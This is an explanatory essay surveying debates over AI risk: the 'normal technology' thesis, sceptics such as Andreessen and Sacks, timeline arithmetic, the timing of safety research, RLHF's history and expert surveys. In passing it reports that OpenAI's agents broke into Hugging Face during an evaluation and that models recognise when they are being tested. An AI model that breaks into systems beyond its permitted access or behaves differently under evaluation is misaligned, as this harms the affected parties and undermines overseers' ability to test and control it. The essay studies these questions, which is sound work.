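Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will take decades to transform society even if models improve quickly. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, and don't mean that it is minor. Ezra Klein, who interviewed Narayanan in October 2026 for *Intelligence Isn't Power*, summarised their view as saying that AI is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies for people to use them as a guide.

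Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide technological change into four stages. Researchers improve the methods, companies turn them into products, people begin to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. The last stage is the slowest. When electricity reached factories, owners replaced their central steam engines with electric power and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, after they redesigned factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan says the last stage has barely begun for AI, even in software engineering.

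Commonly cited figures on AI use can hide how shallow that use is. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) adds that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models were released, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. These numbers are old for such a fast-moving field, but in November 2026 Lee Vinsel, who writes the newsletter How to Think About Technology, told a roundtable of historians that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable."

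Unreliable systems slow adoption further. In his keynote, Narayanan distinguishes two agents that both score 70% on a test. One always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, so a company can use it for those. The other has a 30% chance of failing at any task, so it would complete ten in a row only about 3% of the time (0.7^10). None of the agent benchmarks his team examined separated the two. His team also found that, across models released over roughly two years, accuracy rose dramatically while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

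None of this requires AGI to be far off. Narayanan even agrees that AGI is already here, if that means existing models could transform the economy without further improvement once people have spent a couple of decades removing the obstacles to using them. He fits the view that AGI is far off and safety work is premature only if "far off" refers to AI's effects rather than its abilities.

Narayanan's position on recursive self-improvement has also shifted. The 2025 guide said AI researchers were nowhere close to it. In 2026 he said people should take it seriously, though he still denied that it would automatically lead to superintelligence. For example, a better model can't shorten a clinical trial that needs thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. A footnote in the guide accepts that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if developers achieve recursive self-improvement.

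The theory is hard to test in time. Narayanan and Kapoor say a new breakthrough shouldn't make people more sceptical of it, because the theory is about AI's effects, not its capabilities. Their position is consistent, but data showing unusually rapid adoption might arrive only when the change was under way. They hope to reduce this problem by turning their agent-evaluation project into an early-warning system.

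### Resilience, and why it is not dismissal

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it wherever it starts. They doubt that developers can make a model impossible to misuse. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the user wants to sell shoes or steal passwords, so they would rely more on email filters, secure browsers and trained staff. To guard against biological weapons, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. They also support incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more funding for research on AI risks.

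They oppose most attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few companies or governments. The knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, and one stolen model could defeat a policy that relied on secrecy. Restrictions would also concentrate power, which they fear more than a rogue superintelligence. They acknowledge that releasing models openly helps more people defend themselves but could make a superintelligence harder to contain if they are wrong about the danger.

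Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", by which they mean that nobody knows whether the risk is really zero and further research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the uncertainty. People who think a risk may be zero can still want to measure it. Narayanan and Kapoor also treat mass surveillance, inequality and job losses in particular occupations as serious dangers.

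The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument but not their conclusions about safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he argues that AI's unpredictable new abilities make it different enough from normal technology to justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). They conceded that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Slow adoption therefore gives little protection against misuse, and their case depends on whether defenders can use AI at least as well as attackers. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and they admit that American governments have so far done little to prepare.

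Their argument about misalignment has a similar gap. They expect organisations to test a system on minor tasks before giving it important ones. An organisation would stop using a robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly long before letting it run a factory. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any customer had trusted them with an important decision. That is hard to reconcile with the guide's statement that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that better security at Hugging Face might have stopped the agents, which is what resilience is for. That answer supports stronger defences, but gradual deployment still didn't provide the protection they expected.

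### How much anyone can know in advance

*AI as Normal Technology* also makes a careful version of the claim about knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor don't try to describe what comes after the advanced AI they foresee. They argue that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but could not have predicted electricity or computers. This is a reason not to design controls for machines we can't yet foresee, but we can still work on controlling existing systems. The essay describes many ways to do that, such as limiting their access to data and having simpler, more reliable AI supervise more capable AI.

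LeCun's comparison with jets has the same limit. It is most persuasive if AGI will work very differently from today's models, as he expects, because research on, for example, the written reasoning of language models might then be of little use. If Pachocki is right that present methods could soon lead to recursive self-improvement, researchers already have an early version of the machine they need to study. In 2015, Ng could reasonably say there was no such machine. Anyone who makes the same argument today has to explain why studying systems that prove famous theorems and break into other companies' computers would teach researchers little about AGI.

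## The claim that nothing is wrong, and critics often mistaken for its holders

The dismissive view is that advanced AI poses no serious risk, whenever it comes. Its holders can't rely on AGI being far off, as Ng did in his Mars comparison, because the claim has to be true of machines much more capable than today's. In surveys, only a small minority of AI researchers say that the problem Russell described isn't real. The view has serious arguments behind it, but it seems more common than it is because people often attribute it to critics who believe something else.

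### Why advanced AI might be safe

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, argued in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with ambition. In his view, intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching a goal and doesn't supply the goal, and humans have both intelligence and ambition because evolution produced both. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar point in 2019 in *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argued that animals developed a drive to dominate because it helped them survive, and that nobody has to build one into a machine. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He wrote that AI is code that people own and control, and that it won't come alive "any more than your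 toaster will."

Most people who worry about AI accept Pinker's premise, because Russell's argument requires only that a machine have a goal, not that it be alive or want to dominate anyone. LeCun replied to Russell that a machine would resist being switched off only if people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine were foolish enough to give it a crude goal with no safeguards. That reply implies that safeguards are necessary, so their dispute is about engineering.

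Pinker also trusts engineers to test a system before they let it run anything important. He cites Russell's remark that civil engineers just call their work building bridges, not building bridges that don't fall down. Russell meant this as advice to a field that had not yet made safety part of its ordinary work. The record of bridges, lifts and airliners supports Pinker, but engineers have to see a fault before they can fix it, and faults are harder to see in models that recognise when they are being tested. LeCun has also said that language models are not controllable, and he wants to replace them with a design that has guardrails built in. His confidence therefore depends partly on a design nobody has built yet, while companies keep scaling up the kind he distrusts.

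Companies also have a commercial reason to be careful, since customers avoid products that hurt them. Andreessen uses the profit motive only to argue that AI will reach everyone instead of enriching a few owners. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's "AI czar" until spring 2026, comes closer to arguing that it will make companies careful. In September he held that safety is the developers' job, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. When the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX urged a slowdown that month, Sacks answered that they didn't need the government's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*.

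The commercial argument is weak because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of an accident that would cost the world $100 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $1 trillion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $10 billion, so it has reason to spend at most a hundredth of what removing the risk is worth to the world. Competition makes this worse, because a company that slows down alone may give its rivals the lead. Governments usually deal with such gaps through liability and regulation. Sacks has complained that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants "a DMV for AI", referring to the agencies that license American drivers. Fortune (2026) objected that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

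Many people also find the dismissive view plausible because earlier warnings about technology turned out to be wrong. Andreessen writes that electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet all set off moral panics. The economics blogger Noah Smith writes on Noahpinion that people can imagine catastrophes from many technologies, including video games so absorbing that nobody has children. If such stories are easy to invent, a story about an AI catastrophe is weak evidence that AI is dangerous.

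But Smith's examples also include nuclear weapons, which he agrees might kill everyone. Andreessen accepts that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, and that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about. Humanity's survival so far is also weaker evidence than it looks. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, something that has not happened in n trials has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next one. For 20 major technologies and no extinctions, that is about 4.5%. The rule ignores everything else people know about technology, so 4.5% is not an estimate for AI, but it shows that 20 survivals alone can't establish that the risk is close to zero. People also could not have observed any other record, because an extinction would have left nobody to observe it.

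Andreessen also calls the fear unscientific. He asks what would falsify it and how people would know they were entering a danger zone. Those were fair questions in 2023, and researchers still can't answer them fully. But he doesn't say what would falsify his own claim that AI "doesn't have goals". The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face is hard to describe without mentioning goals of some kind.

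Much of the rest of his argument is about motives. He says that it isn't enough to attack people's motives, but then describes the AI risk movement as a cult and its professional researchers as "paid to be doomers". *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a blog post by investors at Point Nine, criticises him for psychoanalysing his opponents instead of addressing the issue. His own firm invests in AI companies, so a reader who discounts the researchers' views because of their salaries would have to discount his essay too.

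### What Andreessen, Sacks and Krishnan deny

Even Andreessen doesn't fully hold the dismissive view. He dismisses the idea of machines escaping control, but he thinks AI in the wrong hands could be disastrous. He rejects four commonly mentioned risks: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful content, cause mass unemployment or produce crippling inequality. He accepts a fifth, that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, though he thinks existing laws and AI-assisted defence can deal with it. He says the greatest risk is China winning global dominance in AI. His firm apparently still stands by the essay, since in January 2026 it reissued *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, a 2023 podcast about the essay.

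Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes the statements by Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, then the White House's senior policy adviser on AI. Both date from August 2025, when OpenAI's model GPT-5 had disappointed many users. Krishnan wrote that the "notion of imminent AGI" had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong". This denies only that AGI is near. It's also too strong, because one disappointing model can make AGI within a year or two less likely but can't disprove it. Krishnan's complaint about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027 and soon kills everyone, was also about the date. When one of the scenario's creators moved the date back, he felt misled, according to Marcus's *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*.

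Sacks went further, writing that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" in a post that New Savanna's *David Sacks on the current state of AI* (2025) reproduces in full. He said they had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he said, the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking each other, and models were becoming more specialised. He called this a "Goldilocks" situation but added that it "could change". He described a marriage of corporate and state power as the most likely dystopia, which is a serious danger from AI, though a different one from extinction.

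The close race Sacks described is evidence against the idea that one company had already begun a runaway. It is much weaker evidence that AI is safe, since several companies with similar models could each lose control of one, and competition leaves them less time to prevent it. Piper's version of the case for concern never depended on a sudden take-off, and Russell told Obsolete that the case "isn't about imminence". Sacks also wrote that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, a claim that became harder to defend after the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in 2026.

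His public statements in 2026 show a partial change. In January, while still in office, he called the "doomer" mindset a "self-inflicted injury" to the United States, Fortune reported. In June, he said there was "very little evidence" of an imminent catastrophe but that "we're open to evidence", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. He also described Anthropic's model Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon", an important admission about misuse that he did not extend to loss of control. By September, he was calling the alarm a political ploy and suggesting that someone had "orchestrated" a worried researcher's resignation from Anthropic, Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Krishnan was due to leave the White House at the end of June to start an AI policy institution, according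 to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*.

Other officials criticised the alarm without denying the risk. In October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that alarmism without solutions was not leadership. He also said that AI labs must take responsibility for their risks and that the United States would propose a warning system with China for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

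### Critics who put present harms first

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender co-wrote a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, and Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Gebru, Bender and two co-authors objected that the letter focused on imaginary digital minds when companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. They wanted binding rules for those companies. Their attitude to the AI industry was much closer to that of the letter's signatories than to Andreessen's.

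*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes the quarrel as one between two stereotypes, "Ethics" and "Alignment", that fit real people badly. It does find a real disagreement about the danger. People on the ethics side generally think the probability of uncontrollable AI is negligible in the foreseeable future, if such AI is possible at all. Many of them therefore agree with Andreessen on this point, but they think AI is already doing serious harm, for example through biased decisions in policing and hiring. They also tend to prioritize people who are already disadvantaged, so they might put present harms first even if they accepted a higher estimate of extinction risk.

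The technology critic Paris Marx, for example, has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes companies' products look more powerful and their ordinary harms look smaller, as Wennerberg (2026) recounts in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*. In the newsletter Disconnect, Marx also attacked Andreessen's essay for promising AI assistants in every part of life without "even a hint of the potential downsides". Both writers reject the extinction story, but Marx does not share Andreessen's wish to spread AI everywhere as fast as possible.

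The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, similarly argues that boosters and people who warn of extinction both support the idea of AI with supreme capabilities. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, notes that the chief executives' warnings came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Lennard writes that, whatever the executives believe, such talk is a "highly convenient" way to avoid known harms.

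A warning can be both convenient and true, so this argument doesn't show that the danger is unreal. The claim about distraction can be partly tested. In survey experiments with about 10,800 people, published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. The experiments measured readers' concerns, not how funders spend money or legislators spend time, where critics say the distraction does the most damage. Bristow and colleagues point out that the two sides often support the same policies and that both believe technology companies don't take their responsibilities seriously.

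### People who think the risk is real but tiny

Some sceptics have considered the argument and give it a low but nonzero probability. Superforecasters' estimates are much lower than specialists', though not zero. LeCun has put the chance of extinction from AI below 0.01%, less than the chance of extinction from an asteroid. At exactly 0.01%, the expected number of deaths would still be about 800,000 (0.0001 × 8 billion). That could justify a modest research programme, like the one that tracks asteroids, but hardly a halt to all AI development.

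Andreessen's objection to the reply "You can't prove it won't happen!" is strongest when the estimated probability is tiny. Multiplied by an enormous loss, a tiny probability can seem to justify almost any sacrifice, and nobody can measure such a probability well. The objection has much less force against someone like Irving, who thinks the probability is about 50%. Someone with a low estimate can also raise it in response to new evidence, whereas someone who dismisses the risk would first have to give up a principle about what machines are.

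### Four questions to ask about a quoted sceptic

A sceptic quoted in a news story may be disputing how soon advanced AI will arrive, whether it will be dangerous, whether work on the risks is useful now, or which risks deserve attention. Only those who deny the danger can be claiming that nothing is wrong, and even they may be denying only one kind of danger.

| Statement | What the speaker denies | What the statement leaves open |
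|---|---|---|
| Krishnan: imminent AGI is "effectively proven wrong" | The date | How dangerous AGI would be when it came |
| Ng in 2015: like worrying about overpopulation on Mars | The date and the usefulness of work now | Whether an evil AI could exist one day |
| Andreessen: AI "doesn't have goals" | The danger of AI turning on people | The danger of people misusing it |
| Lennard: talk of existential risk is "highly convenient" | The choice of topic | Whether the risk is real |
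| Marx: a "science fictional storyline" | The danger of an apocalypse, and the choice of topic | The harm AI is doing now |

One person can raise different objections to the same warning about AI. In September 2026 Bill Gates said on NBC that AI was powerful enough to drive events that cause a billion deaths, and called for federal laws. On October 1, Sacks reposted two clips in response, as Terzo (2026) reported in *Silicon Valley Investor David Sacks Torched Bill Gates*. In one, Sacks is credited with saying that there are "no facts or evidence" for such numbers, which disputes the size of the danger. In the other, the question is how Gates would stop Chinese models from developing the same capabilities. That question is about whether American laws would work, and it would make little sense if the capabilities were harmless.

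## Why a distant date does not show that there is no risk

Simple arithmetic shows how much a sceptic leaves open by disputing only the date of AGI. For each future year, multiply the chance that AGI arrives in that year by the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe if it arrives then. The total risk is the sum of the results:

total risk = sum over all years of (chance that AGI arrives in that year × chance of catastrophe if it does)

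A later date directly changes only how likely AGI is to arrive in each year. If AGI is certain to come eventually, a delay by itself moves the risk into later years without making it smaller. A delay reduces the total risk only if it makes AGI less likely ever to arrive, or less dangerous when it does.

### A worked example

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it does come, they gave a 25% chance of it by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. This example counts AGI as arriving when the panel agrees that it exists, and assumes that it has a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe whenever it comes.

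| By the year | Chance that AGI has arrived | Risk of catastrophe from AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% (0.80 × 0.25) | 1% |
| 2050 | 40% (0.80 × 0.50) | 2% |
| 2065 | 60% (0.80 × 0.75) | 3% |
| 2100 | 80% | 4% |

Three quarters of the century's risk comes after 2039. If someone with these forecasts learned for certain that AGI wouldn't arrive before 2050, more than twenty years from now, that would rule out 40% of the original probability. The remaining 60% would consist of 40 points for AGI later in the century and 20 for no AGI by 2100. The chance of AGI by 2100 would then be 40/60, or about 67%, and the risk would fall by only about a sixth, to about 3.3%.

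A date can be distant enough to make the risk this century much lower. Using the same 5%, someone who gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving by 2100 should put that risk at 0.05%. Ng's "hundreds or thousands of years" in 2015 implied something like that 1% chance. But this is a much stronger claim than a median date of 2050 or 2060, and few people who now call AGI far off would make it.

The 5% is only for illustration. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites one survey in which the median expert gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI, and another in which experts gave an average chance of 18% for an existential catastrophe. Using 18% instead of 5% would raise the risk by 2100 from 4% to 14.4%.

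Multiplying medians from different groups can also mislead, even when every median is accurate. Suppose one expert gives an 80% chance of AGI by 2100 and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it comes, a second gives 10% and 5%, and a third gives 90% and 60%. Their median answers are 80% and 5%, which multiply to 4%. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 0.8%, 0.5% and 54%, with a median of 0.8%. The 4% in the table therefore shows only that a median date in the middle of the century is compatible with a substantial risk, not how large the panel believes the risk is.

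### Whether a later AGI would be safer

The example also assumes that AGI is equally dangerous whenever it comes. If preparation halved the danger for arrivals after 2050, the total risk by 2100 would fall from 4% to 3%. Having time to prepare is the best reason to find a distant date reassuring, but it makes AGI safer only if people use that time for safety work. Anyone who says this work is unnecessary because AGI is far off, yet expects AGI to be safe because there is plenty of time, is relying on other people to do it.

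A later AGI could also be more dangerous. In *Broad Timelines*, which Forethought published in March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord considers how the world might differ if AI transforms society in 2035 instead of 2028. Different companies may lead the field, perhaps because a financial crash has ruined today's leaders. American export controls may have pushed China to build a better chip industry of its own. High unemployment may have made voters more willing to regulate AI, which could help. But people who warned about catastrophe may have lost influence because years had passed without one. Nobody knows whether these changes would make AI more or less dangerous overall.

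### When distance is a reason to wait

Distance can still be a good reason to put off some kinds of work. Ord, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the case in a 2014 essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He wrote that people are "nearsighted with respect to time", because the further off a threat is, the less they can tell about its form, its likelihood and how to reduce it. He imagined someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She might later learn that AI was not the most important risk, that she had worked on the wrong part of it, that ordinary AI research would have solved her problem anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

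This puts a number, though only a guess, on the view that it is too early to act. Ord still saw a case for starting early, because some work is worth more the earlier people do it. A field heading in the wrong direction loses less if it changes course early. People who train early can use their skills for longer. He thought an hour spent bringing others into the field could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in sequence, just as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next, so adding many researchers at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure about this last reason. The examples he knew of from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most, not decades.

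Ord therefore recommended spending the next decade mostly on growing the field, improving people's skills and setting priorities, and leaving most research on specific risks for later decades. He allowed some early technical work, for instance to find out whether a risk was credible or to win academic respect for the subject. When he wrote, the median expert in a survey of 174 gave roughly human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and a subgroup of leading researchers put that date at 2050. His decade of preparation ended in 2024, so on his schedule the time for technical research would have come by now even if forecasts had not shortened.

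The danger of being too late is a weaker reply to Ord than it seems. Suppose a year of research is worth 1 unit if done today and 10 if done in 2039. The panel's medians imply a 20% chance that AGI arrives by then. Even if that made the later work worthless, waiting would still be worth 8 units on average. Ord uses the same reasoning in *Broad Timelines* to defend slow projects. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he sees about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will come first, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value.

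### The case for hedging

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who was also at the Future of Humanity Institute, found a better reason for early technical research. If AGI comes soon, few people will have worked on making it safe, so each extra person matters more. Ord wrote in a postscript to his essay that this "can be a large effect."

Cotton-Barratt (2015) modelled the idea in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. Nobody knows how hard it is to make AGI safe. It might take a hundred researcher-years or a million. He argued that when the difficulty is that uncertain, each doubling of total effort adds roughly the same chance of success, whether from 100 researcher-years to 200 or from 10,000 to 20,000. The value of one extra researcher-year is therefore proportional to 1/x, where x is the total researcher-years people will have done by the time they need the answer.

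For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that AGI comes early, after 100 researcher-years of safety work, and an 80% chance that it comes late, after 2,000. An extra researcher-year aimed at the early case is worth 0.20/100, or 0.002, in arbitrary units, and one aimed at the late case is worth 0.80/2,000, or 0.0004. A year spent preparing for early AGI is therefore worth five times as much, even though early AGI is only a quarter as likely.

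Cotton-Barratt's full comparison also includes how useful today's work will turn out to be. With "soon" meaning within 20 years and "later" meaning 20 to 70 years away, the formula is:

value of soon-work ÷ value of later-work = (p_soon ÷ p_later) × (n_soon ÷ n_later) × (r_later ÷ r_soon)

Here p is the probability that AGI arrives in that period, n is the relevance of work done now, and r is the total work that people will have done before AGI arrives. Nearsightedness was Ord's reason for waiting, but in this case it is a reason for research aimed at an early AGI, because people today can see more clearly what that would require.

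Cotton-Barratt asked a few colleagues at the institute to estimate each ratio. Their medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to about 3.3, so on these estimates an extra unit of work aimed at an early AGI was about three times as valuable as one aimed at a later AGI. Another version of the model assumes that work done now attracts more and more work until AGI arrives. In that version the result depends on how much work people have already done on each case, and the medians give 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, which makes work aimed at a later AGI about 1.5 times as valuable as work aimed at an early one. Cotton-Barratt built the two versions to err in opposite directions and expected the true value to lie between their results.

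The inputs are too uncertain to settle the question. Five to eight people estimated each one, and they disagreed widely. The 3.3 becomes about 0.12 with all the lowest estimates and 153 with all the highest. Cotton-Barratt himself pointed out that switching from one colleague's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion. His model is more useful as a reply to people who think early AGI can be ignored just because its probability is low. A fivefold difference in probability can easily be smaller than the difference in how many people will have worked on the problem.

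Early AGI no longer looks so unlikely, either. The Forecasting Research Institute's medians imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and another 40% between 2050 and 2100, a ratio of 1 where Cotton-Barratt used 0.22. Keeping his other inputs, that change raises his results from 3.3 to 15 and from 0.66 to 3, so preparing for the earlier period comes out ahead in both versions. The periods don't match his exactly, and the other inputs are guesses from 2015. Far more people work on AI safety now, which may have changed the ratios of past and future work in either direction.

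The assumption about doublings also matters a great deal, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledged. If making AGI safe needs at least 1,000 researcher-years and an early AGI would leave time for only 100, then one more year of work achieves nothing in the early case. People who think superintelligence poses this problem have a reason to try to delay it instead of adding researchers.

The expectation that much more safety work will be done if AGI comes later could also be wrong. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* cites a rough estimate that funding linked to effective altruism grew by 37% a year from 2015 to 2021. At that rate, funding would grow about 23-fold in a decade, providing far more money for later work. But one of the two funders the essay names as examples, the FTX Foundation, collapsed in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange that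 funded it. The essay's subtitle says that "we should probably be spending more now".

Ord's current median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He thinks governments, universities and civil society should do more to prepare for the possibility that it arrives early. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be overdoing this, by planning as if it will arrive early and so neglecting projects that take five years or more. He also notes that safety research is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work today more valuable, sometimes by enough to outweigh the chance that it will come too late.

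He rejects waiting until the experts agree, because the uncertainty will probably last until AI is already transforming the world, and by then only crude responses will be possible. He compares a government that picks the most convenient credible date to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview by Rob Wiblin recorded in July, lists "treating 'we don't know' as permission to carry on as usual" among the common mistakes.

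### A safety method that outlived its first experiments

Ord and Cotton-Barratt were reasoning about what early research might achieve, and some of that research is now old enough to judge. In June 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) worked on a version of Russell's problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Reinforcement learning trains a system to earn a numerical reward, but nobody knows how to write a reward that captures everything people want from a task like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The researchers cited Russell's work and other recent concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values, and thought that communicating people's real aims to these systems would be a significant step towards addressing those concerns.

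Their method lets people recognise good behaviour instead of defining it:

1. The system acts in a video game or a simulation, and a person compares two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long.
2. A separate neural network, the reward predictor, learns to give higher scores to the clips that people prefer.
3. The system learns to behave in ways that earn high predicted scores, and people compare new clips of the result.

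If the predicted rewards in two clips add up to A and B, the method estimates the chance that a person will prefer the first as e^A/(e^A + e^B). For example, scores of 2 and 1 give a chance of about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these estimates fit the choices people made. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback, without anyone writing a formula for a backflip. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its surroundings.

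The method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers applied it to language models from 2019, first to simple tasks and then to summarising text, following instructions and holding conversations (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). OpenAI said when it announced ChatGPT that it had trained the model with RLHF. Anthropic used it for Claude and Meta for its Llama models. Developers now combine it with other methods, and the fastest progress is in training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Lambert still considers RLHF the technique that made ChatGPT's success possible.

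This is a clear counterexample to the claim that safety research cannot make progress until the systems it is meant for exist. Christiano and colleagues were working with Atari games and simulated robots in 2017, and their method later became a standard part of training chatbots. It carried over because it requires very little knowledge of how a system works inside, only that the system can learn from a reward. Research on the detailed workings of one kind of model is much more likely to have the problem Ord calls nearsightedness.

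RLHF is much weaker evidence that early research reduces existential risk. It trains a system to do what people approve of, and people can approve of the wrong thing, especially when they can't judge the work. It also doesn't guarantee good behaviour in new situations. Sparrow, an early RLHF model, wrote racist poems. Some safety researchers think RLHF did harm overall, because it made chatbots profitable and intensified the race to build more powerful AI.

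Other people might have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano and colleagues list a long line of earlier work on learning from human ratings, including experiments from 2009 in which people trained systems by giving feedback. They described their main contribution as making the approach work for much more complex behaviour. If companies would have done the same a few years later to improve their products, the early start only brought the method forward by those years. Ord thought one way early research could lose its value was that "this work was going to get done anyway".

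### A research programme that its leaders gave up

MIRI's experience also supports the too-early view. In 2017 it began looking for new foundations for AI that would be easier to align and would not rely on gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that developers still use to train nearly all modern AI. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes Nate Soares, then its executive director, as saying that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

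Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried out the idea badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Only the last explanation clearly fits the claim that researchers knew too little about AGI to choose a useful problem. MIRI kept most of the work private, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

He also lost hope because MIRI was moving too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive, and he wrote that the whole field of AI alignment was "working under a deadline". This reason is hard to reconcile with the too-early view, because starting later would have made any shortage of time worse. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) said that alignment research inside and outside the organisation had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It concluded that governments should suspend development of the most advanced AI, not that researchers should have waited.

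The "largely failed" verdict applies to the programme that began in 2017, not to MIRI's earlier work. In its strategy update from early 2024, MIRI wrote that it spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities interested in existential risk, and in 2013 turned to Agent Foundations, theoretical research on how goal-directed systems reason and make decisions. It also wrote that no one had made much progress compared with what was needed. A MIRI employee was more positive in a personal comment on the organisation's 2025 fundraiser post on a forum for effective altruists (MIRI, 2025). The employee thought Agent Foundations had clearly been worth doing and that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee also considered a research push in 2020 and 2021 the right bet, even though it had produced essentially nothing.

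That judgement comes from an insider, but a failed project may still have been worth funding if it was cheap and success would have been valuable enough. MIRI's entire budget was $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. One celebrated success and one admitted failure can't show how often early research proves useful, since people remember both because of how they turned out. The success does refute the claim that early research is never useful, but not the more careful claim that most of it is less useful than the same work done later.

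Ord's advice to build the field first has had better results than MIRI's technical programme. In *Broad Timelines*, he recalls first meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years earlier and not knowing what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to found. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want to hire them. Dafoe didn't need to know how AGI would work to start training people who could advise governments about it.

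## What three large surveys of AI researchers found

Each of these views has well-known supporters, so it takes a survey to show how common each one is among AI researchers. The best evidence from before 2024 comes from three surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which asked researchers nearly the same questions about dates, danger and safety work in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, October 2025) reports the last two surveys and compares them with the first.

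### Who answered

All three surveys went to people who had recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 the organisers invited 1,634 authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 352 replied (about 22%). AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) went to a random half of the authors from the same two conferences, and 738 replied (17%). In 2023 the organisers added three more conferences and a journal. They had 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 replies (15%).

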